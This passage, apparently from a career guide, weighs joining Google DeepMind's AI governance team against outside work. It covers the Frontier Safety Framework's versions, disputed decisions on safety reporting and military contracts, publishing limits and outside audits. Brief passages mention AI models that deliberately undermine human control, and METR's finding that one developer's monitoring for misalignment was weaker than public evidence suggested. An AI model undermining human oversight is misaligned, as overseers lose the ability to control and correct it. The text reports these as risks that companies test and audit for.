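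Universities give established researchers the most freedom to choose a topic, including questions that nobody in power is asking yet. For example, Dafoe's work on how competition limits control over technology covers centuries of history and had no immediate use for an executive, but it bears directly on what his team can hope to achieve.

The university route is slow and further from decisions. 80,000 Hours generally advises people who want policy careers against doing a PhD, which can take more than six years in the United States. It makes exceptions for people who study in the UK, where the degree is shorter, and for those who want research-heavy jobs outside US policy. These exceptions could cover many people interested in Dafoe's team, which used to ask for a PhD or equivalent experience.

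How much the delay matters depends on when a researcher expects to be most useful. Todd recommends planning for at least the next five to ten years. He points out that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost year after about five years of work, since five years at the higher rate produce as much as six at the old one. That favours a short course or a master's degree over a long PhD for anyone who expects the crucial decisions soon.

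Research funding may also become tighter in the United States. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that total federal science funding was likely to fall in 2027. The $5 billion pledge is for using AI in science, so it may do little for people who study how to govern AI.

### Outsiders have ties too

Leaving the companies doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Dafoe founded GovAI, perhaps the most obvious alternative to his team, and it still lists him as an affiliate. A GovAI researcher who criticises Google DeepMind is therefore criticising his employer. There is no public evidence that this has softened GovAI's research, but critics worry about this kind of connection inside companies.

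Grants create other ties, because any nonprofit that depends on one large donor has a reason to avoid offending it. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports work on AI risk. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this in its review, and also thanks Shah for his comments.

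People who want government jobs also have reasons to be careful. Elmore fears that ties to AI companies discourage people from speaking about the danger. Cotton-Barratt accepts that they may, but his impression is that people seeking jobs in AI policy face more pressure to stay quiet. In Washington, donating to one party can rule someone out of posts under the other.

The US job advertisement for Dafoe's team offers equity, so a researcher there would gain personally when Google does well. Someone at a think tank may worry about what a funder or future employer will think, but usually has no financial stake in the company they are studying.

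## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence on influence and independence

People who favour working inside Google DeepMind and people who favour working elsewhere disagree about whether inside advice changes the company's decisions, whether staff can say what they think, and whether the job gives staff better options later. Evidence can help with these questions, but very little of it is about Dafoe's team.

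### Does inside advice change what the company does?

The best sign that it does is the Frontier Safety Framework, which Dafoe helped to introduce and which Google uses when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers three kinds of misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. It also covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research and AI that undermines human control. Google follows roughly the same steps for each:

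1. It works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, and sets a Critical Capability Level, the least a model would have to be able to do.
2. It tests each new frontier model before the first release outside the company. An alert threshold slightly below the critical level leaves a margin in case models improve quickly between tests.
3. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. This usually combines security, to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, with safeguards such as monitoring users and training the model to refuse dangerous requests.
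4. If a model reaches the critical level, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body has to accept it before the model's release.

Google doesn't name that body or say whether Dafoe's team has any role in it.

Google also leaves itself a lot of room for judgement. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Google's strictest security recommendation is for a model that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI at about the same cost, but the company stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt the recommendation. These clauses fit Dafoe's view that competition limits what one company can do alone, but they also allow a careless rival to lower Google's standard.

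Google has revised the framework three times:

| Version | Date | Main contents or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security levels, introduced safety cases for misuse, and began to address models that deliberately undermine human control |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added manipulation, and extended safety cases to large internal uses of models that greatly speed up AI research |
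| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks, and described the risk process in more detail |

Most of these changes made the framework broader or more demanding, but the testing schedule became looser. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that, under version 1.0, Google DeepMind planned to retest its models whenever training compute grew sixfold or after three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval. The company tests before a new model's first release and then judges whether later versions have changed enough to need another full assessment. Shah, who helped write version 2.0, would rather test at regular intervals. The company may test more often than the document requires.

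Dafoe's own part is clearest in the first two versions of the framework. He and two colleagues signed the announcement of version 1.0, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which credits a "Frontier Safety Team" with coordinating the work. For version 2.0, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) credits five developers, including Shah and Lewis Ho, Dafoe's co-author on international institutions. They worked under nine leaders, including Dafoe and Hassabis. Dafoe didn't sign the announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), though he may still have contributed.

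Google would probably have published some framework without Dafoe. Anthropic already had one, and governments were pressing companies to make safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit, held a few days after Google released version 1.0. Dafoe and his colleagues are more likely to have affected the framework's contents. The critic Zach Stein-Perlman titled his 2024 assessment *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

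A framework matters most when following it means giving something up. At the end of September 2026, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment under the framework, so the framework was at least part of the process. But Google had other reasons to be careful. Anthropic had already restricted a model in the same way, and in June the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two other models.

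#### Decisions that went the other way

On 4 February 2025, the day version 2.0 came out, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In the Washington Post, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) compared the new principles with a copy archived on 30 January, which still listed four uses Google would not pursue. Hassabis, whom Dafoe had joined the company to advise, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together, including on national security (Fortune, 2025).

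The next dispute was about safety reporting. At Seoul, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain how outsiders took part in testing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published the model card, the document that usually describes safety tests, 22 days later. TIME found that the card contained little about safety, and that Google published detailed results only on 28 April. Google had called the release experimental, but it offered the model to all its free users within days.

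That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promise. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter and set out its own case in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google DeepMind told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But it told TIME that the institute received the model only after its release, so the institute's tests can't have informed the decision to launch. It is less clear whether Google broke its promise, because the signatories asked for a fixed timetable for future reports, which suggests that the original promise didn't specify the timing.

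Google's reporting has improved since then. The detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro took up 17 pages, while the Argon report is more than 90 pages long and came out within about a month of the model's limited release. Advice from inside the company may have helped, and so may California's law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. If the law did help, that would be a success for people working outside the companies.

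The most divisive decision concerned military work. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Records that The Intercept sued to obtain show close ties between the military and four AI companies, including Google, as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

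Several employees left in protest, including a Google director (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*) and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori objected to current military contracts, not a speculative AI apocalypse. The BBC spoke to several Google DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were preparing to leave, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) and EconoTimes.

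Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, tried to stop the agreement from inside the company and describes the attempt in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Turner raised the matter over lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists. Dean wasn't obviously hostile to the appeal, since he had already signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in. Turner also proposed a framework, but the company never evaluated it and then quietly signed the deal.

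This is one person's account of a campaign outside their normal job, and a governance researcher would have an official way to raise such concerns. But Turner's experience suggests that reaching a sympathetic senior person isn't enough when the company has strong political and commercial reasons to go ahead.

These decisions don't show whether Dafoe's team opposed them, supported them or had no say. Some people who worry about AI risk also think democratic countries should have the best military AI, so they wouldn't count the weapons decision or the Pentagon agreement as failures.

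Inside advice seems to have shaped how Google tests and releases its models, but there is no public example of it stopping something that Google's leaders badly wanted to do. A single well-documented delay or lost contract that executives attributed to the team's recommendation would be such an example. Candidates can't read the team's memos, but in an interview they can ask for an example of a decision the team changed and what Google gave up as a result.

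### Can staff speak and publish freely?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder, including by introducing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and some said the company was reluctant to release work that made Gemini look bad compared with its rivals. The company had also reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws, and Google DeepMind said its teams could still publish.

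Those interviews were with scientists, and the rules may affect Dafoe's team differently. A paper on international institutions reveals few trade secrets, so the embargo may matter less. Concern for Google's image could matter more, since governance researchers study how companies behave. The team's members can still publish some work, as *From AGI to ASI* appeared more than a year after the rules tightened.

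The DeepMind Institute, which opened in September 2026, gives staff another outlet. It presents its essays as their authors' own views, and one of them criticises a competitor. That is some progress if the company really did block the ChatGPT paper, but criticising a competitor is much easier than criticising one's employer. The Guardian's June 2026 profile of Iason Gabriel is even weaker evidence of independence, because few of the company's researchers could expect such a wide audience. A paper by a current team member arguing against one of Google's decisions would be far more convincing.

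People who have left can speak more freely, as Turner and Liguori did. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox revealed this, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements.

The clearest recent dispute about current staff also took place at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit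 that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the rules. It would be unfair to assume that Google DeepMind would act the same way. Still, a governance researcher there would handle similar information and talk to similar outsiders, so it makes sense to ask what the company allows before joining.

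#### Can outsiders see enough without insiders?

If outside experts could see everything important, fewer people would need to take company jobs and accept their limits. METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows some of what access makes possible. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

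So an outside group with good access can find problems that ordinary readers can't, and can publish an unwelcome verdict. But METR's review covered one section of one company's report, and METR saw the withheld examples only because Anthropic shared them. The OpenAI dispute suggests that outside evaluators also depend on insiders who feel able to talk to them.

Google's outside testing is set to expand. Its Argon report has sections on independent safety testing, and the company gave the US government early access to the model. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment is voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

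The auditors will be more useful if they can see models before release, speak to staff privately and publish findings without the company's approval. But even good auditors mostly check what a company has done. They are unlikely to be present when executives are choosing between plans, which is when Dafoe hopes his team can help. Better access for auditors would therefore weaken the case for joining a company to find out what it is doing more than it would weaken the case for joining to give advice.

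### Does the job widen or narrow later choices?

A job at a frontier AI company can build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, knowledge and reputation that make later work more effective. Someone who has seen how a company decides to release a model has knowledge that a regulator or think tank needs. The job can also make leaving harder, and people who campaign against the companies may lose trust in someone who takes it.

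Jade Leung is the best example of someone whose time at an AI company didn't rule out a senior government post. Leung moved from GovAI to OpenAI and later to the UK AI Security Institute, in a role that includes helping to test OpenAI's models. It is harder to say whether working at OpenAI helped Leung get the post, since Leung was already an experienced governance researcher before joining the company.

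Toby Shevlane, who worked with Dafoe at the company, led the 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, then left to co-found Mantic, a start-up that builds AI systems to forecast world events. His move suggests that experience in the job can be useful outside governance. Whether such a move counts as a success depends on what the person wanted from the job, because someone who leaves governance research may do less to reduce the risks that drew them to it.

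Daniel Kokotajlo's career shows both the financial pressure on insiders and the weight that people give to their views. He was a governance researcher at OpenAI and left in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, although this put at risk equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, according to the New York Times. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the equity back. He then founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. His time at OpenAI probably made readers take his warnings more seriously.

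Most people would find it much harder to risk that much money. Google's staff are in a somewhat better position, because Alphabet's shares trade publicly and employees can sell them once they receive them. Employees who leave early would still lose any shares they hadn't yet received. Shares can also complicate a move into government, since US officials generally have to sell them or stay out of decisions that affect their value.

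Contracts can also delay a move. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's AI staff in Britain had agreements barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year, on full pay. This would matter to someone hoping to move to Anthropic, but should matter much less to someone going to a think tank or the civil service. It isn't clear whether such terms apply to Dafoe's team, so applicants should check before signing.

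The loss of trust is the hardest drawback to measure. Campaigners such as Elmore regard these jobs as harmful in themselves, so a former employee may have to work harder to earn their confidence. Leung's appointment suggests the British government doesn't share this attitude. Turner and Liguori may have gained credibility with Google's critics by resigning, but it is too early to know how that will affect their careers. The same is true of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

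These people are a biased sample. Leung is visible because of a senior job, and Kokotajlo because of a public break with a famous company. People rarely write articles about a researcher who spends four years writing memos and then takes an ordinary job at another technology firm, or who wants to leave but can't afford the pay cut. There is also no way to know what these people would have done if they had stayed at a university.

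A better test would compare the later careers of everyone who has left Dafoe's team since 2021 with those of people of similar age and experience who left GovAI. Nobody has published such a comparison. But the team is small, and many former members probably list their jobs online, so an applicant could do a rough version in an afternoon and then ask a few of the former members whether they would take the job again.
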